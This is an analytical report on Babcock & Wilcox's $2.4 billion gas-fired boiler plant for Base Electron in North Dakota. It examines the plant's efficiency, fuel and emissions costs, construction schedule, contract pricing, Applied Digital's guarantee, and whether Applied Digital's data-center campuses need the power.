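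The steam leaves the turbine at a pressure too low to do more work and passes into a condenser, where cold surfaces turn it back into water. This condensation creates a near-vacuum at the turbine's outlet, which lets the turbine extract more work from the steam. Pumps then push the water, now called feedwater, through a series of heaters and back into the boiler.

The condenser also accounts for the plant's largest energy loss, typically about half of the energy in the fuel. Boiling water takes a great deal of heat, and the steam releases that heat when it condenses, at a temperature too low to be useful. Most of the remaining loss goes up the chimney.

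A simple-cycle plant drives its turbine with hot gas instead of steam. A compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, where natural gas burns in it. The hot combustion gas then expands through the turbine, which drives both the compressor and a generator. The exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees, taking much of the fuel's energy with it. The textbook chapter *Natural gas generators* gives an efficiency of 30% to 35%.

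In a combined-cycle plant, a heat recovery steam generator uses that exhaust to make steam for the second turbine, as Basin Electric (2025) explains in a flyer about its Bison station. Most of the heat for the steam therefore comes from fuel that has already produced electricity.

### The efficiency claim

Engineers compare power plants by heat rate, the fuel energy a plant uses to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a lower heat rate is better. In America they measure it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 10,000 is 34% efficient (3,412 divided by 10,000).

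The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, collects heat rates from plant owners. The 2024 averages below for existing plants come from its *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*. The figures for new plants come from its *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), which lists the inputs to the agency's forecasting model.

| Gas-fired plant | Existing plants, Btu per kWh | Efficiency | New plants, Btu per kWh | Efficiency |
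|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler and steam turbine | 10,337 | 33% | not listed | – |
| Simple cycle | 10,999 | 31% | 9,142 to 9,447 | 36% to 37% |
| Combined cycle | 7,548 | 45% | 6,226 | 55% |

Among existing plants, boilers use about 6% less fuel on average than simple-cycle turbines. But that average includes old turbines, which are much less efficient than the new ones Applied Digital would have bought.

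B&W gave no heat rate in its November announcement, so it has to be estimated. A gas-fired boiler typically puts about 85% of the fuel's energy into steam. A conventional 300-megawatt steam turbine turns roughly 43% or 44% of that into electricity, and the plant's own pumps and fans use about 4% of the output. Together, these give an efficiency of about 35.5%, or a heat rate of about 9,600. That is 5% worse than EIA's figure for a large new simple-cycle turbine and 2% worse than its figure for a smaller model derived from a jet engine. Cummins did not say which turbines he had in mind, but "on par" seems a fair description.

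Simple-cycle plants are a low standard for a data center's power supply because utilities mostly run them for a few hours at a time, when demand is highest, so their fuel costs matter less. According to EIA's *Use of natural gas-fired generation differs in the United States* (2024), simple-cycle plants produced about 13% of their maximum output in 2022, gas-fired steam plants about 16%, and the newest combined-cycle plants about 66%. Of the 9,274 megawatts of gas-fired capacity that operators added in 2023, four-fifths was in combined-cycle plants and none was in steam plants. EIA expected owners to retire gas-fired steam plants as the fleet became more efficient. Base Electron has ordered a kind of plant that other American power producers had stopped building, for a purpose that usually calls for combined-cycle plants.

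### Gas and carbon dioxide at 1.2 gigawatts

Suppose the plant has a heat rate of 10,000, which is between the estimate above and the average for existing steam plants. A reasonable figure for a combined-cycle plant is 7,000, since EIA puts the newest ones below that.

Each of Bison's two 745-megawatt units can burn about 4,295 million Btu of gas an hour in its turbine, according to the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality's *Air Quality Effects Analysis for Permit to Construct ACP-18273 v1.0*. Each can burn another 1,209 million in duct burners, which heat the exhaust further to raise more steam. With the turbine and duct burners at full capacity, that works out to about 7,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The rate should be lower with the duct burners off, because their heat generates electricity only through the steam side of the plant, which is less efficient.

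Running at full output for 24 hours, 1.2 gigawatts of capacity would generate 28.8 million kilowatt-hours. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the boilers would burn 288 billion Btu of gas a day, or about 278 million cubic feet. A combined-cycle plant would need about 195 million cubic feet to generate the same electricity.

If the plant ran at full output for 8,000 hours a year, about 91% of the time, it would produce 9.6 billion kilowatt-hours and its boilers would burn 96 trillion Btu of gas. Each million Btu releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit about 5.1 million metric tons a year. The combined-cycle plant would emit about 3.6 million.

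The extra fuel comes to 28.8 million units a year, and its cost rises in step with the price of gas:

| Gas price per million Btu | Boiler plant's annual fuel bill | Combined-cycle plant's annual fuel bill | Extra cost of boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $192 million | $134 million | $58 million |
| $3 | $288 million | $202 million | $86 million |
| $4 | $384 million | $269 million | $115 million |
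| $6 | $576 million | $403 million | $173 million |

The gap would be about 12% wider if the boilers achieved 9,600 and the combined-cycle plant matched EIA's 6,226 for new ones.

The plant may not run for 8,000 hours a year, because it will sell through the grid, and grid operators generally call on the cheapest available plants first. With gas at $3, fuel for a megawatt-hour would cost $30 in the boiler plant and $21 in a combined-cycle plant. On a windy night, North Dakota's wind farms could undercut both, and Applied Digital could use that power while Base Electron's boilers sat idle. If the plant ran only as much as the average gas-fired steam plant did in 2022, the extra fuel would cost about $15 million a year at the same gas price, but Base Electron would have to recover the cost of a $2.4 billion plant from a sixth of the electricity it could produce.

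### The speed claim

By late 2025 the main manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold most of their output for several years ahead, and new buyers commonly faced delivery dates around the end of the decade. EIA assumes that a simple-cycle plant takes two years to build and a combined-cycle plant three, but those times don't include the wait for a turbine. B&W's design avoids that wait because it uses steam boilers instead of gas turbines.

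A boiler plant still needs steam turbines. Combined-cycle plants need them too, so the boom in gas power also brings more orders to steam turbine factories. B&W has reserved Siemens Energy slots for its next project before receiving the full order, which suggests that it does not expect steam turbines to be readily available. Manufacturers rarely publish delivery times for large utility boilers because few American customers now order them.

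Whole-plant schedules are a better test, because a power station also needs permits, foundations, a gas supply and a grid connection, whatever equipment it uses. Bison is the obvious comparison because it is large, new and in the same state. North Dakota's regulators approved it in August 2025, and its two units are due in 2029 and 2030, according to POWER Magazine's *New Gas-Fired Power Stations Planned for North and South Dakota*. Basin Electric began grading the site in August 2025, started driving steel piles for the foundations after receiving the air permit in December, and expected equipment to arrive in late 2026.

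The utility Ameren Missouri applied in July 2026 to build a 2,100-megawatt combined-cycle plant at West Alton, which it expects to open in 2031, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ameren Files for 2,100 MW Gas Plant in MO* (2026). Ameren also has approval for Big Hollow, an 800-megawatt simple-cycle plant due in 2028, Power Technology reported. An Arkansas cooperative planned to break ground in summer 2026 on a 900-megawatt simple-cycle plant near Naples, Texas, and to have it running by 2029, according to the radio station KKYR. POWER Magazine described a small gas turbine plant at Toronto, South Dakota.

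| Plant | Type | Size in megawatts | Milestone | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Electron, North Dakota | Boilers | 1,200 | Hopes to break ground in spring 2027 | Second half of 2030 |
| Bison, North Dakota | Combined cycle | 1,490 | Grading began in August 2025 | 2029 and 2030 |
| West Alton, Missouri | Combined cycle | 2,100 | Applied to state in July 2026 | 2031 |
| Big Hollow, Missouri | Simple cycle | 800 | Has state approval | 2028 |
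| Naples, Texas | Simple cycle | 900 | Planned to break ground in summer 2026 | By 2029 |
| Toronto, South Dakota | Gas turbines | 145 | Construction to begin in spring 2027 | End of 2029 |

The simple-cycle plants are all due before Base Electron's. The Toronto plant is the least favorable comparison for B&W because its construction should begin in the same season as Base Electron's and finish at least six months earlier, although it is only an eighth of the size.

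B&W has a better case against combined-cycle plants. Basin Electric announced Bison in January 2025, ten months before B&W's limited notice, which partly explains Bison's earlier finish. Ameren's West Alton plant is closer in time. Ameren filed its application before Base Electron had filed for its state permits, yet expects to open later. Based on these dates, boilers save between a few weeks and a year and a half.

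Still, all these schedules come from owners who had presumably arranged for their turbines already. For Applied Digital, the comparison depends on which turbines it could have bought in November 2025 and when they would have been delivered. Cummins said the company had evaluated some but did not give their delivery dates. If the turbines would have arrived in 2029 or 2030 and then needed to be installed, boilers starting in late 2030 would be ready at about the same time as a simple-cycle plant, or somewhat earlier.

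Equipment does not seem to be delaying the project now. Base Electron hopes to break ground about a year and a half after the limited notice, and ready-made boiler drawings cannot shorten that wait. The company then expects construction to take roughly three and a half years, no faster than EIA assumes for a combined-cycle plant.

### Cost per kilowatt

The contract's $2.4 billion for 1.2 gigawatts works out to $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Bison, at nearly $4 billion for 1,490 megawatts, comes to almost $2,700. On these figures, Base Electron is paying about a quarter less per kilowatt.

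But the two prices probably cover different things. The $2.4 billion is what B&W may charge for engineering, equipment and construction. The owner of a power plant usually also pays for land, permits, a gas pipeline, a grid connection, its own staff and the interest on its loans during construction. Bison's figure is the owner's total investment, so it probably includes more of these costs. According to Minot Daily News, Base Electron's spokesman, Tyler Hamman, presented the project in November as a $2.4 billion plant, so it is unclear whether the company has counted its other costs. If those came to about $820 million, they would eliminate the apparent price advantage over Bison.

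Other recent gas projects cost about as much per kilowatt as Bison, or more:

- Evergy's two planned 710-megawatt units in Missouri would cost $4 billion, or about $2,800 per kilowatt, according to Roush's *Evergy’s $4 billion Buchanan Bluffs gas plant plan* (2026).
- The Toronto plant would cost about $2,600 per kilowatt, including a 4.9-mile transmission line.
- A 694-megawatt plant in Nebraska will cost $3.1 billion, or nearly $4,500 per kilowatt, according to Larson's *Nebraska Public Power District Breaks Ground on 694-MW Princeton Road Station* (2026). It combines gas turbines with piston engines and can burn a second fuel.

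EIA's 2026 model assumptions give a much lower cost of $960 per kilowatt, before interest, for a large combined-cycle plant in the northern Plains. The utilities' budgets suggest that this figure is far out of date. *RECOST Q1 2026* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, found that gas plants became riskier and more complex to build during 2025, and that their costs varied too much for a "typical" figure to be useful. The Bison comparison is therefore a rough guide to what Base Electron would have paid for a combined-cycle plant.

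If the $820 million saving on the plant is real, it avoids loan payments of about $84 million a year, assuming a 20-year loan at 8% interest. The extra gas costs $86 million a year when gas is $3 and the plant runs for 8,000 hours. On those terms the two designs cost about the same, and an earlier start would be a bonus. If Base Electron has to spend another $400 million on things that B&W's price leaves out, about half of the saving disappears, and the boilers cost over $40 million a year more than the turbines.

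### Running the plant

Operators have to warm a large boiler's thick metal parts slowly to avoid damaging them, so a cold boiler can take many hours to reach full power. A simple-cycle gas turbine usually takes well under an hour. EIA groups gas-fired steam plants with simple-cycle plants as types that can start and reach full power quickly, which overstates how fast large boilers can start. A boiler that is already hot can change its output steadily over several minutes, which suits the fairly constant demand of a large data center. AI computing can raise or cut that demand within seconds as jobs start and stop, which is too fast for any of these plants to follow. The grid would absorb most of those swings for a plant that is not wired directly to the campus.

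Hot weather usually reduces a gas turbine's output more than a boiler plant's. Warm air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it and produces less power, an effect that EIA includes in its regional costs. A boiler plant also loses some efficiency in hot weather because its condenser runs warmer.

Young promised "redundant" power, and having four separate units helps provide it. If one fails, 900 megawatts remain, whereas Bison loses half its capacity when one of its two units stops. If each unit works 90% of the time and breakdowns are independent, four 300-megawatt units would provide at least 900 megawatts about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for two 600-megawatt units. But small failures would be more frequent with more units, and all four would be working together only 66% of the time. The units could also all stop at once if they shared a gas pipeline or transmission line that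 failed.

The boilers need much more cooling than gas turbines. All of their electricity comes from steam, compared with about a third in a combined-cycle plant, and a simple-cycle plant has no steam to condense. With ordinary cooling towers, a gas-fired steam plant evaporates very roughly 500 to 600 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 1.2 gigawatts running at full output would use 14 to 17 million gallons a day. A combined-cycle plant would typically use less than half of that. Base Electron could use air cooling instead, which saves nearly all the water but costs more and reduces output on hot days. B&W did not mention cooling in its November announcement. The site is in Oliver County, which borders the Missouri River, so a large supply of water is nearby.

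Natural gas contains little sulfur, and the main pollutants from burning it are nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and carbon monoxide. In its permit analysis for Bison, the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality calculated emissions of up to 614.5 tons of nitrogen oxides and 1,022.8 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Bison's turbines must keep nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million in the exhaust, except during startup and shutdown.

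Large boilers can use similar controls, including low-emission burners and catalysts. Bison has a small auxiliary boiler that is limited to 0.011 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu of gas. If Base Electron's boilers met the same limit and ran at full output all year, they would emit about 580 tons, roughly a sixth more than Bison for each megawatt of capacity. Good controls can therefore keep local pollution close to that of a combined-cycle plant, but they do not reduce the additional 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide that come from burning more gas.

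### When an earlier start is worth the extra fuel

An earlier start is worth something only if the data centers are finished, have tenants and cannot get power elsewhere in the meantime. At the rent Applied Digital gets for Delta Forge 1, campuses using the plant's whole output would bring in about $21 billion over their leases, or $1.4 billion a year if the leases run 15 years, a common length. Most of that has to pay for the buildings and their operation. If Applied Digital kept a quarter, each year of waiting for power would cost it about $350 million.

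The fuel penalty is smaller each year but lasts much longer. With gas at $3 and 8,000 hours of running a year, 20 years of extra fuel would cost about $850 million in today's money, again discounted at 8%. Base Electron would buy the gas, but Applied Digital would probably bear much of the cost through its power price. If boilers were no cheaper to build than a combined-cycle plant, they would have to start almost two and a half years earlier to pay for their extra fuel, or nearly five years earlier with gas at $6.

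B&W's original schedule would have passed this test at $3. A plant opening in 2028 would have started about three years before a combined-cycle plant due in 2031, a lead worth about $1 billion. With the start now in late 2030, the lead is closer to one year and worth about $350 million. To benefit from choosing boilers, Base Electron would need to spend at least $500 million less on construction than it would on a combined-cycle plant, or run the boilers heavily for only a few years and keep them in reserve once cheaper power reaches the grid.

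## Whether Applied Digital needs the power

The short seller Wolfpack argued that Applied Digital did not need the plant. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Wolfpack found that Applied Digital's "more established" campuses already had grid power. It also concluded, from what the company had told local governments, that two planned projects would "rely on existing grid power". Applied Digital says the plant is for later growth. Barchart's *APLD Q1 Deep Dive* likewise said the plant was meant to secure power for more campus growth in the Dakotas.

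Both sides could be right. Every lease that Applied Digital has announced begins at least two years before the plant could open, so those campuses must start with power from other sources. The case for the plant depends on computing capacity that Applied Digital has yet to lease, and on the condition of the grid by 2030.

### Load and supply at each campus

The leased megawatts below come from the results Applied Digital (2026) published in July, and they cover only computing equipment. The figure for Polaris Forge 1 is the 1,410-megawatt total minus the figures for the other four campuses.

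| Campus | Location | Leased megawatts | Tenant | Power source | Start of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | Ellendale, North Dakota | 400 | CoreWeave | Grid, through Montana-Dakota Utilities | October 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Harwood, North Dakota | 200 | Hyperscaler, probably Oracle | Grid, through Cass County Electric | Full operation in early 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 3 | North Dakota | 300 | A second hyperscaler | Grid, probably through Montana-Dakota Utilities | 2027 |
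| Delta Forge 1 | Boyce, Louisiana | 300 | Same as Polaris Forge 3 | Grid | 2027 |
| Delta Forge 2 | Unnamed southern state | 210 | Same as Polaris Forge 3 | Not announced | First half of 2028 |

The total had not changed by October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). That month, Applied Digital also agreed to develop a 50-megawatt, wind-powered AI data center in Texas with Soluna (Prior, *Soluna Holdings*, 2026).

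Ellendale was an easy place to find power. According to the State of North Dakota's *(VIDEO) Applied Digital Aligns Climate and Energy to Transform Data Centers*, the surrounding area has strong winds and many transmission lines. Those lines also bring in electricity from gas-fired and other plants in the middle of the state. By the end of June, 175 megawatts of computing capacity were live in Ellendale. That month, Applied Digital (2026) borrowed $1.59 billion, mostly to build another 150-megawatt building at the campus.

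Harwood is the best-documented case. Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026) puts the campus's need at about 280 megawatts. Minnkota Power Cooperative, a wholesale supplier, will provide all of it, and Cass County Electric will deliver it, according to Minnkota's *Data Center FAQs*. Applied Digital chose the site because the existing transmission lines had power available, Government Technology reported. Paul Matthys, who heads Cass County Electric, said the cooperative could already serve the campus without disrupting its members, although the campus would roughly double the cooperative's peak demand.

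Matthys described the data center as "first off and last on" for that power. If a storm or a surge in demand leaves the cooperative short, the campus must cut its use and run on its own diesel generators. More power plants in the region would make some of those interruptions less likely, but they would not help when a storm brings down the local lines.

The slowest part of the Harwood project was also in power delivery. Applied Digital is spending $75 million on a substation and a high-voltage line for the site. In April its chief financial officer, Saidal Mohmand, called the substation the "longest pole in the tent" but said that progress was on schedule, according to MarketBeat. He also said that the utility and the other parties still had to finalize the energy services agreement, which sets the terms of supply. Applied Digital did not list a completed agreement among the highlights of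 its July results.

Montana-Dakota Utilities signed a deal in June to serve a 430-megawatt Applied Digital campus in North Dakota (Scott, 2026, *Montana-Dakota Utilities Signs Power Deal With Applied Digital*). The campus is very likely Polaris Forge 3, because Polaris Forge 3 has as much computing as Delta Forge 1, which also needs 430 megawatts.

At the Delta Forge ratio, all 1,410 megawatts of leased computing would need about 2,000 megawatts of power. The known figures for Harwood, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 1 total 1,140 megawatts. Ellendale would need roughly 570 more, and it has a utility and a record of opening on time. Delta Forge 2, in the South, would need about 300 megawatts and is the only leased campus without a known source of power.

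Wolfpack was therefore right about the established campuses, and later leases strengthened its argument. When Wolfpack published its report in March, Applied Digital had leased only the 600 megawatts at Ellendale and Harwood. It has since leased another 810 megawatts, all of which should be running before Base Electron generates any electricity.

### How the plant would supply a campus

Electricity from a front-of-the-meter plant mixes with power from other plants and spreads over all the available lines, so nobody can trace it to a particular customer. The Harwood campus already gets its power this way. Minnkota owns a coal-fired plant in Oliver County, where Base Electron wants to build, about 200 miles west of the campus. Minnkota puts power onto the grid there, and Cass County Electric takes power off the grid at Harwood and bills Applied Digital.

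Base Electron would probably need to go through a utility too, because North Dakota does not let customers choose their electricity supplier. It could sell its output to the utility that serves a campus, or sell into the regional market and sign a financial contract with Applied Digital that fixes the price.

If the fixed price were $60 a megawatt-hour and the market price at the plant were $40, Applied Digital would pay Base Electron the $20 difference. If the market price were $90, Base Electron would pay Applied Digital $30. Applied Digital's total cost would be $60 in both cases if the campus's utility charged the same market price. But prices vary from place to place when transmission lines are full. If power cost $40 at the plant and $50 at the campus, Applied Digital would pay $70 in all. A campus close to the plant would have less of that risk.

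This kind of contract protects Applied Digital against high prices but does not ensure that the region has enough power plants. For that, grid operators separately require utilities to secure enough generating capacity to meet their customers' peak demand plus a reserve. The operator gives each plant a capacity credit based on how much power it can reliably produce when power is scarce. A utility can buy that credit from the plant's owner and count it toward its requirement.

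If Base Electron's plant earned credit for 90% of its 1,200 megawatts, it could sell 1,080 megawatts of capacity. With a 10% reserve requirement, that would cover about 980 megawatts of demand, or roughly 685 megawatts of computing. The plant could run 840 megawatts of computing at full output, but the grid operator has to allow for breakdowns.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool both operate in North Dakota. In July, Applied Digital said it was working with "regional utilities" but did not name them or the grid operator. MISO seems more likely because Montana-Dakota Utilities, which already serves Applied Digital, is a member.

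Base Electron also needs a connection agreement before it can sell anything. The operator studies whether the lines can carry the new plant's output, identifies any upgrades needed and calculates what the owner must pay for them. On a crowded part of the grid, this can take years and add substantially to a project's cost. Neither Base Electron nor Applied Digital had announced a signed connection agreement by early December.

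The plant would be most useful to campuses in North Dakota. Most of Louisiana is also in MISO, but transmission capacity between MISO's northern and southern halves is limited, so the plant could offer little dependable support to Delta Forge 1. Most of Texas has a separate grid with only small links to its neighbors, so the plant probably couldn't serve the Soluna project.

### No announced supply agreement

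On 4 March, Babcock & Wilcox said in *Babcock and Wilcox Receives Full Notice to Proceed* (2026) that the plant's output was "intended to supply power" to Applied Digital's campuses "under separate power supply agreements". Applied Digital was more careful in its own filing about the contract, which referred to "potentially" supplying the campuses under "future" agreements, according to the *Class Action Complaint*.

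B&W's wording is hedged too, because a plant can be intended for a customer that never signs. But Applied Digital's use of the word "future" made clear that the supply agreements did not exist yet, whereas a reader of B&W's wording could easily have thought they did.

Applied Digital may still not have signed an agreement to buy the power. In November, Base Electron's spokesman, Tyler Hamman, presented the project, now named the Missouri Bend Energy Center, to a business group in Minot. The company planned to build it "in association with a long-term power purchase agreement with Applied Digital", Minot Daily News reported. Neither company had announced a signed agreement by early December, nine months after B&W received full notice to proceed.

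That order is unusual, because an independent power producer normally signs a buyer first, uses the contract to raise money, and only then tells its builder to start the whole job. But Base Electron has reasons to wait before signing a buyer. It does not yet have its permits, and promising a price for 2030 would be risky until it knows what the grid connection and gas supply will cost.

Still, a supply agreement would be the best evidence that Applied Digital needs the plant. Its new tenants have signed 15-year "take-or-pay" leases, which oblige them to pay whether or not they use the space. If Applied Digital accepted a similar obligation to Base Electron, it would be risking its own money on its forecast of demand. Until the two companies sign an agreement, Applied Digital can buy power elsewhere and Base Electron can look for other customers.

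### The campus next to the plant

The companies have changed their account of whom the plant is for. In November 2025 they said it was for a single AI factory, but by April Cummins was stressing that it would benefit everyone on the grid. Hamman then went back to describing one main customer, saying the plant would support a nearby data center that Applied Digital has proposed in Oliver County.

Applied Digital held a public meeting in Center, the county seat, early in 2026 to discuss its plans for that data center. The next day the county commission imposed a 180-day moratorium on data centers while it wrote rules about where they could go. Some residents wanted the moratorium to last up to three years. Applied Digital responded that it "continues to monitor opportunities" in the state, including the Oliver County area. Around the same time, Base Electron gave B&W full notice to build the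 plant.

The company sounded more committed by September. Dave Nehring, its director of local and regional affairs, told a conference that "what we're building west of Center" would be phenomenal for the county, according to KFGO's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026). Two months later, Minot Daily News still called the data center "proposed".

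This may be Polaris Forge 3. KFGO listed Applied Digital's North Dakota sites as Ellendale, Harwood, Jamestown and Oliver County, and the first two already have their own campuses. But Polaris Forge 3 was under construction in July, when the moratorium should still have been in force, and is due to open in 2027.

Neither possibility does much to support Applied Digital's case that it needs the power. If the Oliver County site is Polaris Forge 3, the plant's main customer is a campus that probably already has 430 megawatts from Montana-Dakota Utilities and will open about three years before the plant. If it is a separate campus, Applied Digital has not announced a tenant for it. A data center that used the plant's whole output would have about 840 megawatts of computing, more than twice what Applied Digital has leased at Ellendale, its largest campus.

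The lack of a tenant is less damaging than it may seem, because tenants do not sign that far ahead. Applied Digital leased Delta Forge 2 in the summer of 2026, less than two years before its planned start in the first half of 2028. On that pattern, it would sign a tenant for a campus opening in late 2030 around the end of 2028 or in 2029.

### Growth beyond the present leases

Applied Digital has plans large enough to use the plant. Cummins expected the power available at Ellendale to pass one gigawatt between 2028 and 2030, according to CRN's *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand*, and the company said that Harwood could also reach a gigawatt with further power agreements. If a gigawatt means the total power used at each site, the two would need about 1,150 megawatts more than their current leases require, which is almost exactly the size of the plant. If it means computing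 alone, they would need closer to 2,000 megawatts more.

Some of this growth may come soon. In July, Cummins said Applied Digital was in advanced talks to lease about 250 megawatts more to two existing customers at their present campuses, according to AllMind. He expected materially higher rents than in the current leases. One of the two expansions, for about 100 megawatts, would fit at Harwood, where the company has leased 200 of the 300 megawatts of computing planned for the first two buildings. Cass County Electric is to supply 280 megawatts of power, enough only for the leased part. An expansion there would need about 140 more, probably well before 2030.

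Applied Digital also uses grid power to run 286 megawatts of data centers for bitcoin miners at Ellendale and Jamestown. Converting them to AI would provide enough electricity for about 200 megawatts of AI computing without a new power plant. But Cummins said in July that the mining business earned the highest return on assets in the company, so he has little reason to give it up soon.

A campus on grid power can still depend on new plants, a point missing from Wolfpack's argument. The three leased campuses in North Dakota would together use about 1,280 megawatts, while the state's largest power station, Coal Creek, produces just over 1,100. North Dakota can absorb some of the new demand because it exports surplus electricity, but if the campuses take that power, the buyers in other states will need to replace it. Applied Digital's utilities can promise it grid power today, but the region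 will need more generation if enough large customers receive the same promise.

This is a good argument for building power plants in the region, but a weaker one for Applied Digital sponsoring this plant. Basin Electric's Bison station will add 1,490 megawatts to the state's supply by 2030, and utilities elsewhere in the region can build too. Applied Digital needs Base Electron only if those other plants will be too late, too small or committed to other customers. Cummins predicted this for North Dakota, but two months later Montana-Dakota agreed to supply 430 megawatts.

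Tenants may also want new generation for political reasons. In March, President Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta are to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers. A hyperscaler trying to keep that pledge might prefer a developer with a new plant, even at a site with enough grid power. Cummins told an analyst in April that utility requirements were already slowing some of Applied Digital's lease negotiations, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Applied Digital's Q1 Earnings Call*.

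On balance, Applied Digital does not need the plant for any campus it has leased to tenants, but it may well need the plant or something like it to keep growing in North Dakota after 2030. Wolfpack's evidence about existing campuses does not show that the order was a pretext, because a company planning for the next decade would also order power before it had tenants.

The front-of-the-meter design also gives Base Electron other possible customers. If the Oliver County campus were not approved, the plant could sell electricity and capacity to utilities across the region, and B&W would still have the same plant to build. But Base Electron would then have to compete on price with wind farms and more efficient gas plants, without a developer willing to pay extra to get power early.

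## Who pays, and who bears the loss if the project stops

Base Electron owes B&W for the plant, but the company is less than a year old and will have no electricity to sell until 2030. Most of the $2.4 billion has to come from investors and lenders it has not named. Until it finds them, B&W's main protection is Applied Digital's guarantee, which Applied Digital can end by paying $100 million or less. If the project stopped with several hundred million dollars of work unpaid, B&W could bear most of the loss.

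### How the price works

In its March filing, Babcock & Wilcox divided the price into a fixed fee of $434,806,756, variable charges for work performed, and "certain other amounts". The fixed fee is about 18% of the total, which leaves about $1.965 billion for the other two parts. In its August quarterly report, the company rounded the variable charges to $2.0 billion and described them as reimbursable costs plus a mark-up.

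B&W has not published the mark-up. If it were 5%, B&W would bill Base Electron $10.5 million for a $10 million payment to a subcontractor. If the same work cost $12 million, the bill would rise to $12.6 million, so Base Electron would pay for the overrun and B&W would earn slightly more. Under a fixed price, B&W would pay the extra $2 million itself. It lost heavily on fixed-price power plants in Europe in the late 2010s.

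The project could run over budget. B&W said in August that a national shortage of boilermakers and other skilled workers had raised its construction costs and hurt productivity at some sites. Base Electron should bear most of any such increase on this project.

Who pays for cost overruns depends on what B&W meant in March by a price of "up to" $2.4 billion. If the figure is a ceiling, B&W pays for anything above it, and a $200 million overrun would cost it nearly half its fixed fee. If it is an estimate, Base Electron pays for the overrun. By August B&W had dropped "up to" and gave the total as $2.4 billion, but that does not settle whether the figure is a ceiling or an estimate.

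B&W has not explained what the fixed fee covers either. In a cost-plus contract, a fixed fee normally covers the builder's profit and head-office costs. It stays the same when costs rise, so the builder has no reason to inflate them, although a mark-up on top gives it some reason to. The fee may also pay for B&W's own engineering. If the whole fee were profit, B&W would make at least 18% on the job, far more than its results so far suggest. The parties can adjust the fee under the contract's general conditions, which in most construction contracts deal with design changes and unexpected site problems.

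B&W still carries some risks under a cost-plus price. It has promised a certain level of performance from the plant and must pay liquidated damages (sums agreed in advance) if it finishes late. It also has to document the costs it bills. At the end of June, B&W had still not fixed weaknesses in its financial controls, and contract accounting was one of the areas it was working on, so a careful customer would want to audit the bills.

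### Why the price rose by $900 million

The price rose by as much as 60% between November 2025 and March 2026, from "over $1.5 billion" to $2.4 billion, for the same four 300-megawatt units. Babcock & Wilcox first called the plant one gigawatt, but said in its March results that the November notice was for 1.2 gigawatts. At 1.2 gigawatts, the price rose from about $1,250 per kilowatt to $2,000.

The price most likely rose from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion because B&W took on more of the work. On the November earnings call, Kenneth Young said the $1.5 billion was all for B&W and covered the boilers, steam turbines and construction, according to the transcript from Equibles. B&W and Applied Digital still had to work through "some of the other elements" of the plant, and Young warned that the total "could be higher depending on final scope". A power station also needs cooling equipment, water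 treatment, transformers and control systems, and B&W may have added many of these.

But Young also said the scope of the whole project would be only "a little bit larger", which suggests less than a $900 million increase. Higher cost estimates probably account for some of the rise. Babcock & Wilcox called the $1.5 billion "estimated" in its November results, and it then had four months to do engineering work and get firmer prices from suppliers. It also had good reason to allow for unexpected costs, particularly if the $2.4 billion is a ceiling. The company did not break down the increase in its March filing.

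The reason for the extra $900 million matters to B&W's shareholders because not all revenue is equally profitable. If it is mostly equipment that B&W buys from other companies and bills at a 5% mark-up, it adds only about $43 million of profit, even though the full amount counts toward the backlog that B&W reported to investors.

### What Base Electron would owe on cancellation

B&W has described the contract's terms for termination and suspension only as "standard". Under American construction contracts, an owner who cancels for its own reasons typically pays for the work done so far and the costs of canceling orders and closing the site. Some contracts add a cancellation fee. The builder does not usually collect the profit on the remaining work.

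Consistent with that pattern, B&W generally counts a contract as backlog once the customer has authorized the work and committed to pay "for work performed", and it warns that customers can cancel. Base Electron will therefore pay the $2.4 billion if B&W builds the whole plant, but it probably would not owe the full amount if it cancelled.

By the end of June 2026, B&W had recorded $131.7 million of revenue from the project, about 5.5% of the contract price. If it earned the fixed fee at the same pace, it had earned about $24 million of it. Had the project been canceled then, B&W would have lost the other $411 million of the fee, unless the contract requires Base Electron to pay some of it.

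Base Electron's cancellation bill can grow quickly even before construction starts. In March, Babcock & Wilcox (2026) announced that it had formally authorized Siemens Energy to supply the steam turbines. Makers of large turbines usually charge more for a cancellation as they buy materials and begin manufacturing. The contract should pass those charges on to Base Electron, but B&W would have to pay Siemens Energy even if Base Electron didn't pay B&W.

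### Applied Digital's guarantee

Applied Digital gave the guarantee "unconditionally and irrevocably", and B&W can invoke it with a written demand. But Applied Digital may end the guarantee in any of these circumstances, according to its own filing, which the plaintiffs quote in the *Class Action Complaint*:

- Base Electron lists its shares on a national stock exchange.
- Base Electron raises at least $50 million in a financing and is up to date with its payments to B&W.
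- Applied Digital pays $50 million by 1 August 2026, and Base Electron is up to date with its payments.
- Applied Digital pays $100 million.

Applied Digital could exit for $50 million only while Base Electron was paying its bills. After a default, exiting would cost $100 million. The plaintiffs mistakenly allege that Applied Digital could exit for as little as $50 million if Base Electron defaulted.

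The broader complaint about the guarantee is sound. Applied Digital can exit the guarantee for $100 million regardless of Base Electron's payments, and doing so ends its existing obligations as well as its future ones. It could receive a demand for $300 million, pay $100 million and owe nothing more. In practice, it has promised B&W about $100 million, or 4% of the contract price.

A project's sponsor usually withdraws its support only after investors and lenders have committed enough money to finish the plant. Here a $50 million financing is enough for the sponsor to withdraw, though it would pay for only about six weeks of B&W's work at the spring 2026 rate. A stock exchange listing is also enough, even if it raises no money.

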